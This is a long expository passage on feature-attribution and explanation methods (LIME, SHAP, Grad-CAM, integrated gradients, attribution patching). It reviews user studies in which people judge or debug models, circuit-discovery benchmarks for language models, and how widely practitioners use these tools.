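For their best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions.

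| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may have come from seeing the same pictures and hearing the same questions twice. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how much. Twelve students had also guessed the cue without explanations, so an attentive viewer could suspect this flaw unaided.

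Two further studies used the newsgroup classifiers described earlier, of which the one with higher test accuracy does worse on web pages. In the first, crowd workers without machine learning expertise saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each worker saw at most six posts, with at most six words highlighted per post. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and way of selecting posts. Workers were good at picking the better classifier with every combination, and best with LIME and submodular pick. Even the greedy method of removing one word at a time worked well, although it had been poor at finding the words that decision trees use, so the task did not require very faithful explanations.

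In the second study, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each read explanations of ten posts and marked words that should not count. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person, and passed each new version to five more people. After another such round they had 250 classifiers, each produced by three people working in succession. Those three together spent just under 11 minutes on average, and they removed about 200 words when submodular pick chose the posts. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers had never seen those pages.

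This experiment is the best evidence in the LIME paper that explanations help people, because it measured the classifier's accuracy on independent data rather than people's opinions. People's task was easy, since anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The explanations helped by picking out such words from the thousands the classifier used.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Guided Grad-CAM, the version with fine detail, with guided backpropagation. They took photographs that contained two kinds of object, made a picture explaining one of the two classes, and asked 43 crowd workers which class it depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM beat guessing by about 11 points. The task tests only whether a picture singles out one class, which it must do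 before people can use it to judge a model.

Another 54 workers compared two networks, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. But maps from guided backpropagation hardly change when someone scrambles a network's weights, so its score of 1.00 is suspicious. The workers may have preferred VGG-16 only because its maps were clearer.

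### Data scientists and SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, a sum of one-feature curves that a user can read directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and the participants noticed 2.5 of them on average.

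In one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the real age with the average, 38, for 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, as careless handling of missing values might do. The model's predictions therefore spiked at 38, but only four of the 11 participants questioned this. One SHAP user ran further tests on the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" SHAP had correctly shown what the model learned, but the test result matched only because both relied on the same corrupted data. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

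Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the others did and were just as willing to deploy the model. One person who saw scrambled SHAP plots explained why education, marriage and race made the prediction sensible. About two thirds of all respondents considered the model ready for deployment, often because of their own intuition or simply because the plots existed.

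Respondents also read the SHAP plots less accurately than the additive model's and found them more mentally demanding. Everyone in both studies had one of the two tools, so the results show that data scientists misread and over-trust SHAP, but not whether they would have found more problems without it.

### Looking for an unknown flaw

The wolf classifier's flaw was easy to guess. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied how people handle less obvious flaws in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

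| Median rating | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on a misleading cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With Integrated Gradients, testers gave the same median rating to the sound model and the one that relied on a misleading cue. For all three methods, most testers reported that the maps for the model relying on the cue did not highlight what they expected, yet many did not reject it. Testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong, which they could see without a map.

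A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a control group. It recruited 200 participants and warned only some of them that the model might rely on misleading cues. It compared SmoothGrad with two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a user-specified concept, and influence functions list the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median recommendations on the same scale.

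| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who were not warned, those who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the flawed model significantly lower than the control group did, but this only moved the median from around "probably yes" to the middle of the scale. The median fell below the middle only for people who were warned and used TCAV, which requires the user to name the suspected concept.

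Tests of the maps themselves suggest why people hesitated. The researchers trained some networks to rely on a small text tag in the corner of an image and confirmed that others ignored it. They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For dog breeds, Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 on the network that relied on the tag and 0.77 on the one that ignored it, so a highlighted tag was very little evidence that a network relied on it. The method distinguished the two networks better on X-rays of hands, where the scores were 0.67 and 0.46.

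A user who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one, where no map can highlight it. The maps for such images differed between sound and flawed networks, but someone checking a single network has nothing to compare its maps with. When the misleading cue was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods revealed it reliably, even to researchers who knew where to look.

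*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It relies on a numerical measure of explanations and did not test them with people. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains a trace of the flaw, but people may still overlook it, as most of the data scientists overlooked the spike at age 38.

### Clinicians and biased models

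Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

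Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Predictions and heat maps | +4.4 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the estimated benefit of the heat maps was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped moderately, but they clearly did not undo the harm the biased model caused.

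The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The heat maps shown to clinicians highlighted features of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. To use this information, a clinician had to notice that the bones were irrelevant to pneumonia and then discount the prediction. Working out that the model was responding to age took a further step.

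When a study reports that explanations helped people, the improvement often came from the model's predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them with attribution methods. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The review lists this as a positive result, but the maps added only 0.8 of the 6 points, and that 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant. In a trial during real emergency-department work, 45 physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

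The reviewed studies measured people's impressions much more often than their ability to avoid a model's errors. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it, but more trust doesn't help if it extends to wrong predictions. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found a benefit, both with explanations designed to counter over-reliance, and two found harm. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. The evidence is also weak overall, since 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias.

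In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. But they had already seen every scan when they got the heat maps, which could explain both gains. A randomized design that accounts for repeated exposure would separate its effect from that of the heat maps. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations, used such a design.

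### When attributions help

Attributions work best for checking whether a model relies on a cue that the user already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) advise users to choose inputs that contain the suspected cue and to explain the class that the cue favours. Both steps require knowing what the cue might be. In the husky study, the two misclassified animals had already hinted to the students that the cue was snow. But a suspicion is not always enough, since participants who had a warning and SmoothGrad maps still gave the flawed model a neutral rating.

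The cue also has to be something that an explanation can highlight. Snow is a region of an image and "Posting" is a word, and both are obviously irrelevant once highlighted. Blur and a patient's age are harder to spot, because blur has no outline of its own and age shows up in an X-ray only through the bones. Gender was easier to spot in the doctor and nurse classifier, because its heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. These heatmaps led Selvaraju and colleagues to a bias that the training data confirmed.

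Choosing which words to delete from a classifier requires knowing which words it uses, but many tasks don't depend on the model's reasons. A clinician making a diagnosis needs to know whether the prediction is right. An attribution doesn't show this, because a model can use the correct part of the lung and still make the wrong prediction. The patient's own data may be more useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which people made less accurate decisions with LIME or SHAP than with the raw data alone.

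Results for the same method can differ between tasks. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives reference rankings from human participants for a task with census data and one with biographies. People who saw a model's prediction with a LIME explanation ranked above those who saw neither on the biographies, but below them on the census data. This comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, but in both tasks people did best when the prediction came with two similar training cases instead of a LIME explanation.

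Predicting what a model will do next depends on its reasons. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 crowd workers studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Their predictions were worse with uninformative explanations than with none. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes that many earlier studies of this kind also failed to find a clear benefit. It changes the task so that participants can edit a text and see how the prediction and explanation change, which lets them test an idea suggested by an attribution directly on the model.

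## Attribution applied to language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. To write an answer, it chooses one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Researchers extend the attribution methods described so far to these longer texts by scoring the words of a prompt. They also use gradients to score the model's internal parts, which shows where in the network a behaviour comes from.

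### Choosing the output to explain

An answer of 200 tokens is the result of 200 predictions, so the user has to choose which number the attribution should explain.

| Target | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of one token | Why this token at this point? | Earlier words of the answer can take the credit |
| Log probability of the whole answer | Why exactly this wording? | A paraphrase counts as a different answer |
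| Difference between two answers | Why this answer and not that one? | The user has to supply the alternative |
| Similarity of new answers to the original | Which prompt words affect the answer? | The scores don't show what changed |

Suppose a model answers a question with "Marie Curie". Once "Marie" is in the text, "Curie" is almost certain, so an attribution for "Curie" may give most of the credit to "Marie", although the question determined both words. Attributing the whole answer to the prompt avoids this problem. The answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so under SHAP a prompt word's score for the answer is the sum of its scores for each token.

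Using the difference between two answers' log probabilities as the attribution target removes effects that the answers share. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The teacher" or "The teachers", with log P(are) − log P(is) as the target. If a change to the prompt doubles both probabilities, this difference stays the same, so the scores reflect the choice between singular and plural rather than how likely a verb is overall.

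### Scoring the words of a prompt

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 10³⁰¹ coalitions. Removing tokens is also awkward, because deleting them leaves broken sentences, and replacing their embeddings (the lists of numbers that encode them) with zeros produces inputs that don't correspond to any word. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with a single baseline to language models that read financial text. It finds that the scores satisfy several requirements drawn from finance, but names the amount of computation as a notable limitation.

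The simplest remedy is to group tokens. If the features are ten paragraphs, the model can be run on every coalition, but the scores no longer show which words in a paragraph mattered. Kernel SHAP and LIME can also sample coalitions of words, as they do for shorter texts. *TokenShapley* (2025) combines Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour search in a prepared store of examples. The method relies on exact matches between tokens, and the store may expose users' information.

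Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME to these models with a method called gSMILE. It alters the prompt, has the model write new answers, and measures how far they are from the original answer. It then fits a weighted linear model, as LIME does, to predict this distance from the words present in the prompt.

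Dehghani applied gSMILE to GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, using 30 or 60 altered prompts in several of the tests. One test prompt was "What is the meaning of life?", whose six words have only 64 possible subsets. A long document would need far more samples or coarser features. The distance between texts also depends on how the software compares them. A measure that rates "safe" and "unsafe" as similar would fail to identify the word that reversed an answer.

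### Words that act together

Even exact Shapley values don't show how parts of a text combine, so they can't distinguish passages that are useful only together from passages that duplicate each other. Suppose a question requires two passages, one naming a film's director and the other giving the director's birthplace. The model answers correctly only when it has both, so each passage scores 1/2 against an empty-text baseline. If each passage instead contained the full answer, either would be enough, but each would still score 1/2.

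An expansion with interaction terms can. Let s be −1 if a passage is present and 1 if it is absent. The model's output is then

both needed: 1/4 − s₁/4 − s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4

either suffices: 3/4 − s₁/4 − s₂/4 − s₁s₂/4

The terms for the single passages are the same, and the interaction term s₁s₂ has opposite signs.

With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, one for each subset of features, but most may be close to zero. *SPEX* (2025) uses this sparsity to find the few large terms. It chooses which words to mask so that it can recover those terms with a decoding algorithm similar to those that correct errors in data transmission. It handles about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction methods handled about 20. On long inputs, it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately. It doesn't need access to the model's internals,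 and it was also tested on the closed model GPT-4o mini.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of model runs needed by fitting boosted trees to the model's outputs and looking for interactions in the trees. It relies on the fact that a group of words that matters jointly usually contains smaller groups that also matter. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), this achieves similar faithfulness with a tenth of the model runs. But people still find complex interactions between words hard to interpret. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, SPEX's results overlapped with the facts people had marked as relevant. Those annotations only listed words, so the overlap doesn't show that the model combined the words as SPEX describes.

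### From words to internal parts

A transformer, the standard type of language model, consists of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP block add their outputs to a running total that all later layers read, so each part can affect every later one. A circuit is a small set of these parts and connections that reproduces one of the model's behaviours.

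Activation patching measures how much one part of a model contributes to a behaviour. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", but replaces one part's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on a contrasting prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". The researcher then records how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" changes. This change is a removal effect whose replacement value comes from a real prompt instead of a zero embedding. Testing each connection takes a separate run, so testing all of them in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, takes 32,491 runs.

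Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

In this formula, a and a′ are a part's activations on the first and second prompts, and y is the target, such as the difference between the model's scores for two verbs. If a neuron's activation is 0.2 on the first prompt and 1.2 on the second, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is (1.2 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.5. Estimating the effects for the whole network takes two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the slopes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections, multiplying the change in the sending part's output by the slope with respect to the receiving part's input.

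The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between the two activations. Suppose the rest of the network computes y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), the saturating function used earlier, and a is 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

| Method | Slope | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | not needed | −1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope over five steps | 0.4 | −0.8 |
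| Average slope over the whole path | 0.5 | −1 |

Attribution patching estimates that the part has no effect because the curve is flat at a = 2. If we start from the second prompt, the slope is 1, so the estimated effect of raising a to 2 is 2, twice the true effect. Averaging the slope along the path, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs, gives the true effect.

### Two ways to average the gradient

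Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which blends the embeddings of the two prompts and averages the slopes over several blends. The score of the connection from part u to part v is

(zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂y/∂(input of v), with slopes taken at e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)

where zᵤ and zᵤ′ are the outputs of u on the two prompts, and e and e′ are the prompts' embeddings. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method needs about five times as many gradient computations as EAP. The blends correspond to no real text. The completeness proof for Integrated Gradients also doesn't carry over, because the path runs through the input embeddings while the formula multiplies by a difference inside the network.

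EAP-IG can also use a more general target, the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered model's probabilities for all possible next tokens are from the original ones. Plain EAP can't use this target because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 on the original prompt, so its slope there is also 0. EAP-IG can use it because the slope is generally not 0 on the blended inputs.

To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues kept its connections intact and gave all the others their activations from the contrasting prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's performance, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the contrasting prompt. They tried six tasks on GPT-2 small:

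- For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG found.
- For naming the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size.
- For a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right next word is "Mary", both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when the target was the difference between the two names. Circuits based on exact patching exceeded 0.8.

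EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects than EAP's did, but its total error was not consistently lower. It ranked the full set of connections less accurately than EAP but did better on the top 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit.

Marks and colleagues instead average the slopes while moving the internal activations from one prompt's values to the other's. This takes longer in deep models because each layer needs separate calculations. They score features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features that people can often interpret. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the early layers. Averaging corrected much of that error.

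Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because the feature circuits also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, and removing some of these errors severely disrupted the model.

The features also helped repair a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. Marks and colleagues had a person inspect the features in the classifier's circuit and remove those irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. As with the words people deleted from the newsgroup classifier, an independent test confirmed that the removed features had hurt the classifier.

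### Results on a shared benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods on the same models, tasks and contrasting prompts. It measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and summarizes the resulting curve with two scores. CPR, the area under the curve, measures how well the circuits perform the task. Higher is better, and a circuit can score above the full model. CMD, the area between the curve and 1, measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so 0 is best.

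The table gives selected results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Each cell shows CMD first and CPR second. "Names" is the Mary and John task, and "science" is a set of easy school science questions.

| Method | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Gemma-2 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.15, 0.26 | 0.06, 1.29 | 0.11, 0.80 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.04, 3.20 | 0.11, 1.04 |
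| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.01, 1.63 | 0.03, 2.07 | 0.30, 0.71 |

The two summaries must come from different selections of connections, because a single selection with a CPR of 3.20 would have a CMD of at least 2.20. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, but plain EAP was competitive. On a model they had trained to contain a known circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.71 and EAP-IG with blended activations 0.81. Exact patching was not always best either. Its CMD for the names task was 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, possibly because the computation it required limited the number of examples.

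In the 2025 shared task, combining the scores of several methods raised the CPR for names on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another entry improved CMD on some tasks by filtering out connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on the measure. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) later used a geometric method to achieve scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

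The largest improvement came from Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a ranking of a model's parts by training on circuits of many sizes. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test data, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It also proves that one step of this training gives, on average, a version of Integrated Gradients, so the later steps can be seen as correcting that estimate.

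They also criticise CPR. A circuit can score far above 1 at some sizes by leaving out parts that oppose the right answer, and this can hide poor results at other sizes. Large circuits also dominate the area under the curve, although the aim is usually to find small ones. On a measure that gives small circuits more weight, Matryoshka Attribution beat Integrated Gradients in some settings and came close behind in others.

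Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that much of Matryoshka Attribution's lead on CPR came from circuits that outperformed the full model. They summed 1 − CMD over twelve combinations of model and task. Out of a maximum of 12, Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0 and their own method, JuntaLearner, scored 9.1. But Matryoshka Attribution recovered the models' performance with smaller circuits.

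### Backups, shared parts and contrasting prompts

Scoring parts one at a time fails when one part can replace another. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the right name into the answer, and backup heads take over when those main heads are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they averaged over tests that kept other parts from compensating, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60. This is the "1 OR 1" problem inside a network. A more accurate gradient can't solve it, because exact patching has it too.

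Their comparison on 15 combinations of model and task also casts doubt on EAP-IG's advantage. They ranked attention heads by score and measured how much performance small circuits retained. Out of a maximum of 1, exact patching averaged 0.59, EAP 0.53 and EAP-IG 0.48. When they ignored the signs of the scores, EAP and EAP-IG were about equal, at 0.43 and 0.44. Averaging the gradient fixes a real failure, but it doesn't produce better circuits in every setting.

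*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method based on actual patching. In the four larger models tested, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to produce comparably faithful circuits.

A circuit can also be faithful without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Circuits of single neurons were more specific, but they varied widely between examples. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits made up only about 4% of a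 typical example's circuit.

The choice of attribution method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, EAP-IG and a method based on relevance propagation found circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Researchers must also choose the contrasting prompt, just as they choose a baseline for an image. Replacing "Mary" with a random name tests a different ability from swapping the two names, and can lead to a different circuit. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a contrasting prompt by computing gradients for several paraphrases of each prompt and looking for directions the gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, this did about as well as the EAP methods or better.

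### Asking the model and translating its activations

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. This is easy, and the reply can express reasons that no list of words or attention heads could. But the reply is another output of the model, and Arora and colleagues note that much of a model's internal computation never appears in its words. A model's statements about itself can also be systematically wrong. For example, models can overstate their confidence, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses EAP-IG to look for the circuits that cause this.

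A model's stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. If the reason given for its advice is a patient's age, the user can change the age in the prompt and see whether the advice changes.

Other tools train a second model to describe the first one's activations in ordinary language. The description can name a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which an attribution to input words can't do. But it can also be fluent and wrong, so it needs the same kind of test as a stated reason. Patching can test it by changing the activations that supposedly carry a concept the description mentions. If the description is right, the output should change.

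None of the studies above shows how well circuit methods work on the strongest models of 2026. The benchmark and the later comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly short prompts with single-token answers. Gradients are still practical to compute in larger models, but outside researchers can't compute them for models offered only as online services. Long answers also rarely have a contrasting answer that matches them token by token.

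Methods that score prompt words can run on closed models, and a user can check a word's effect by changing it and rerunning the model. The scores are harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the method holds that reasoning fixed, the scores may attribute nearly all of the answer to the reasoning rather than the prompt. If the model generates new reasoning for each altered prompt, the scores include the prompt's influence on the reasoning, but each run takes more computation and random variation between answers adds noise.

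## Why the methods are still used

Researchers had published many of the weaknesses of attribution methods by 2022, but use of SHAP has kept growing. ClickPy's *shap* page recorded 7.5 million downloads of the package in one month in spring 2025, and a listing for *shap* recorded 12.3 million in 30 days a year later. Convenience explains part of this growth. Organisations also need to give reasons for automated decisions, and the alternatives have drawbacks too.

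### How widely people use them

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIME and SHAP together have more than 100,000 citations, and calls them the most common explanation methods in practice. Critics also cite the methods, so software figures are a better measure of how much they are used.

| Method | Package | Downloads | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | shap | 12.3 million in 30 days | 25,076 |
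| LIME | lime | 112,705 in a week | 12,200 |
| Integrated Gradients and others | Captum | 108,350 in a week | – |
| Grad-CAM and variants | pytorch-grad-cam | – | 12,875 |

The download figures for LIME and Captum come from DepScope's *lime* and *captum* pages, and the star count for Grad-CAM comes from Gitpedia's *Pytorch grad cam*. According to Anaconda, Captum also contains saliency maps, SmoothGrad and other methods, so its downloads overstate the use of Integrated Gradients through the package.

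The SHAP package gets about 25 times as many weekly downloads as the LIME package. This ratio is rough because, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* page, download counts may include automated software tests and copies made by mirror sites.

The SHAP project also appears more active than LIME. LIME's package dates from June 2020, and Star History's *marcotcr/lime* page shows four new stars and no code updates in a week at the start of November 2026. Star History's *shap/shap* page showed 69 new stars, 19 code updates and 27 resolved issues in a week of March 2026.

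In medicine, the choice of method depends on the type of data. The table draws on four reviews: *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* and *Explainable AI in healthcare*. Some studies used several methods.

| Studies reviewed | Number | Used any explanation method | SHAP | Grad-CAM | LIME |
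|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral cancer, from photographs | 127 | 47 | 3 | 31 | 1 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 16 | 7 | – | 2 |
| Lifestyle and health | 65 | 22 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Healthcare studies on explainable AI | 36 | 36 | about 21 | about 12 | about 11 |

These methods dominate explanation in medical research. Grad-CAM is the most common for photographs and SHAP for tables, a pattern that *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* also reports. But most studies in the first three reviews used no explanation method, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in only 40 of 213 studies.

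Financial firms report much higher use. In a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Of those using AI, 81% used some explainability method, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. The most popular methods were general feature-importance rankings and Shapley values. A firm counts towards the 81% even if it explains only some of its models. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that the survey covered 118 firms and that nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it.

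Scientists also use attributions to suggest hypotheses. For example, they train a model on data about a disease and treat its most important features as candidate causes or markers. Rawal and colleagues describe this as an emerging strategy.

### What practitioners use them for

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 experts from companies and universities, conducted between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. Only four said the methods they used were sufficient for their goals.

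The interviews show that people keep using methods they find inadequate. The experts complained about the large amount of computation required, poorly maintained software and the lack of an agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. The interviews can't show how popular the methods are in general, because the researchers looked for people with experience in explainability and only 15 of the roughly 95 they approached took part.

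By the paper's classification, 13 of the 15 wanted explanations at least partly to justify a model's output to users, clients or regulators. The other two wanted them only for control, one to debug a model and the other to ensure accountability. One data scientist at a consultancy used explanations to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients".

Developers can debug with an explanation that is sometimes wrong, because they can test the suspected fault. A client who needs reassurance will usually not test anything, so an explanation that wins the client's trust can succeed commercially whether or not it is faithful to the model.

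### Convenience

Applying SHAP to an existing model takes three lines of code: one to create the explainer, one to compute the scores and one to draw a plot. Its documentation lists support for the main tree libraries and for Hugging Face language models, with the same commands for each. The software sets a value function by default, and many users never learn that it does.

Attribution also leaves the model as it is. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, see this as the main attraction of explaining a model after training, because developers can keep their most accurate model. This matters even more for models bought from a supplier. A third of the AI applications in the UK financial survey came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. A bank usually can't redesign a supplier's model, but it can apply LIME or Kernel SHAP if it can send inputs to the model. Integrated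 Gradients and Grad-CAM lack this advantage because they need access to the model's internals.

The convenience does not extend to every language. When Zia and Malik plotted scores for words in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, the default software drew the letters in the wrong order and separated letters that should join. Text-recognition software got between 82% and 98% of the characters in the labels wrong. The scores were correct, but a reader could not tell which word each one belonged to. A mid-2026 update to the underlying plotting library improved the default output for Arabic and Persian but broke a workaround that many developers had adopted.

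Cost is a bigger obstacle for language models offered as an online service. Rawal and colleagues count about 500 extra model calls to explain one prediction with SHAP's default settings and 5,000 with LIME's. An employer that screens 1,000 résumés with such a model would pay for 1,000 calls to classify them, then about 500,000 more to explain the results with SHAP or 5 million more with LIME.

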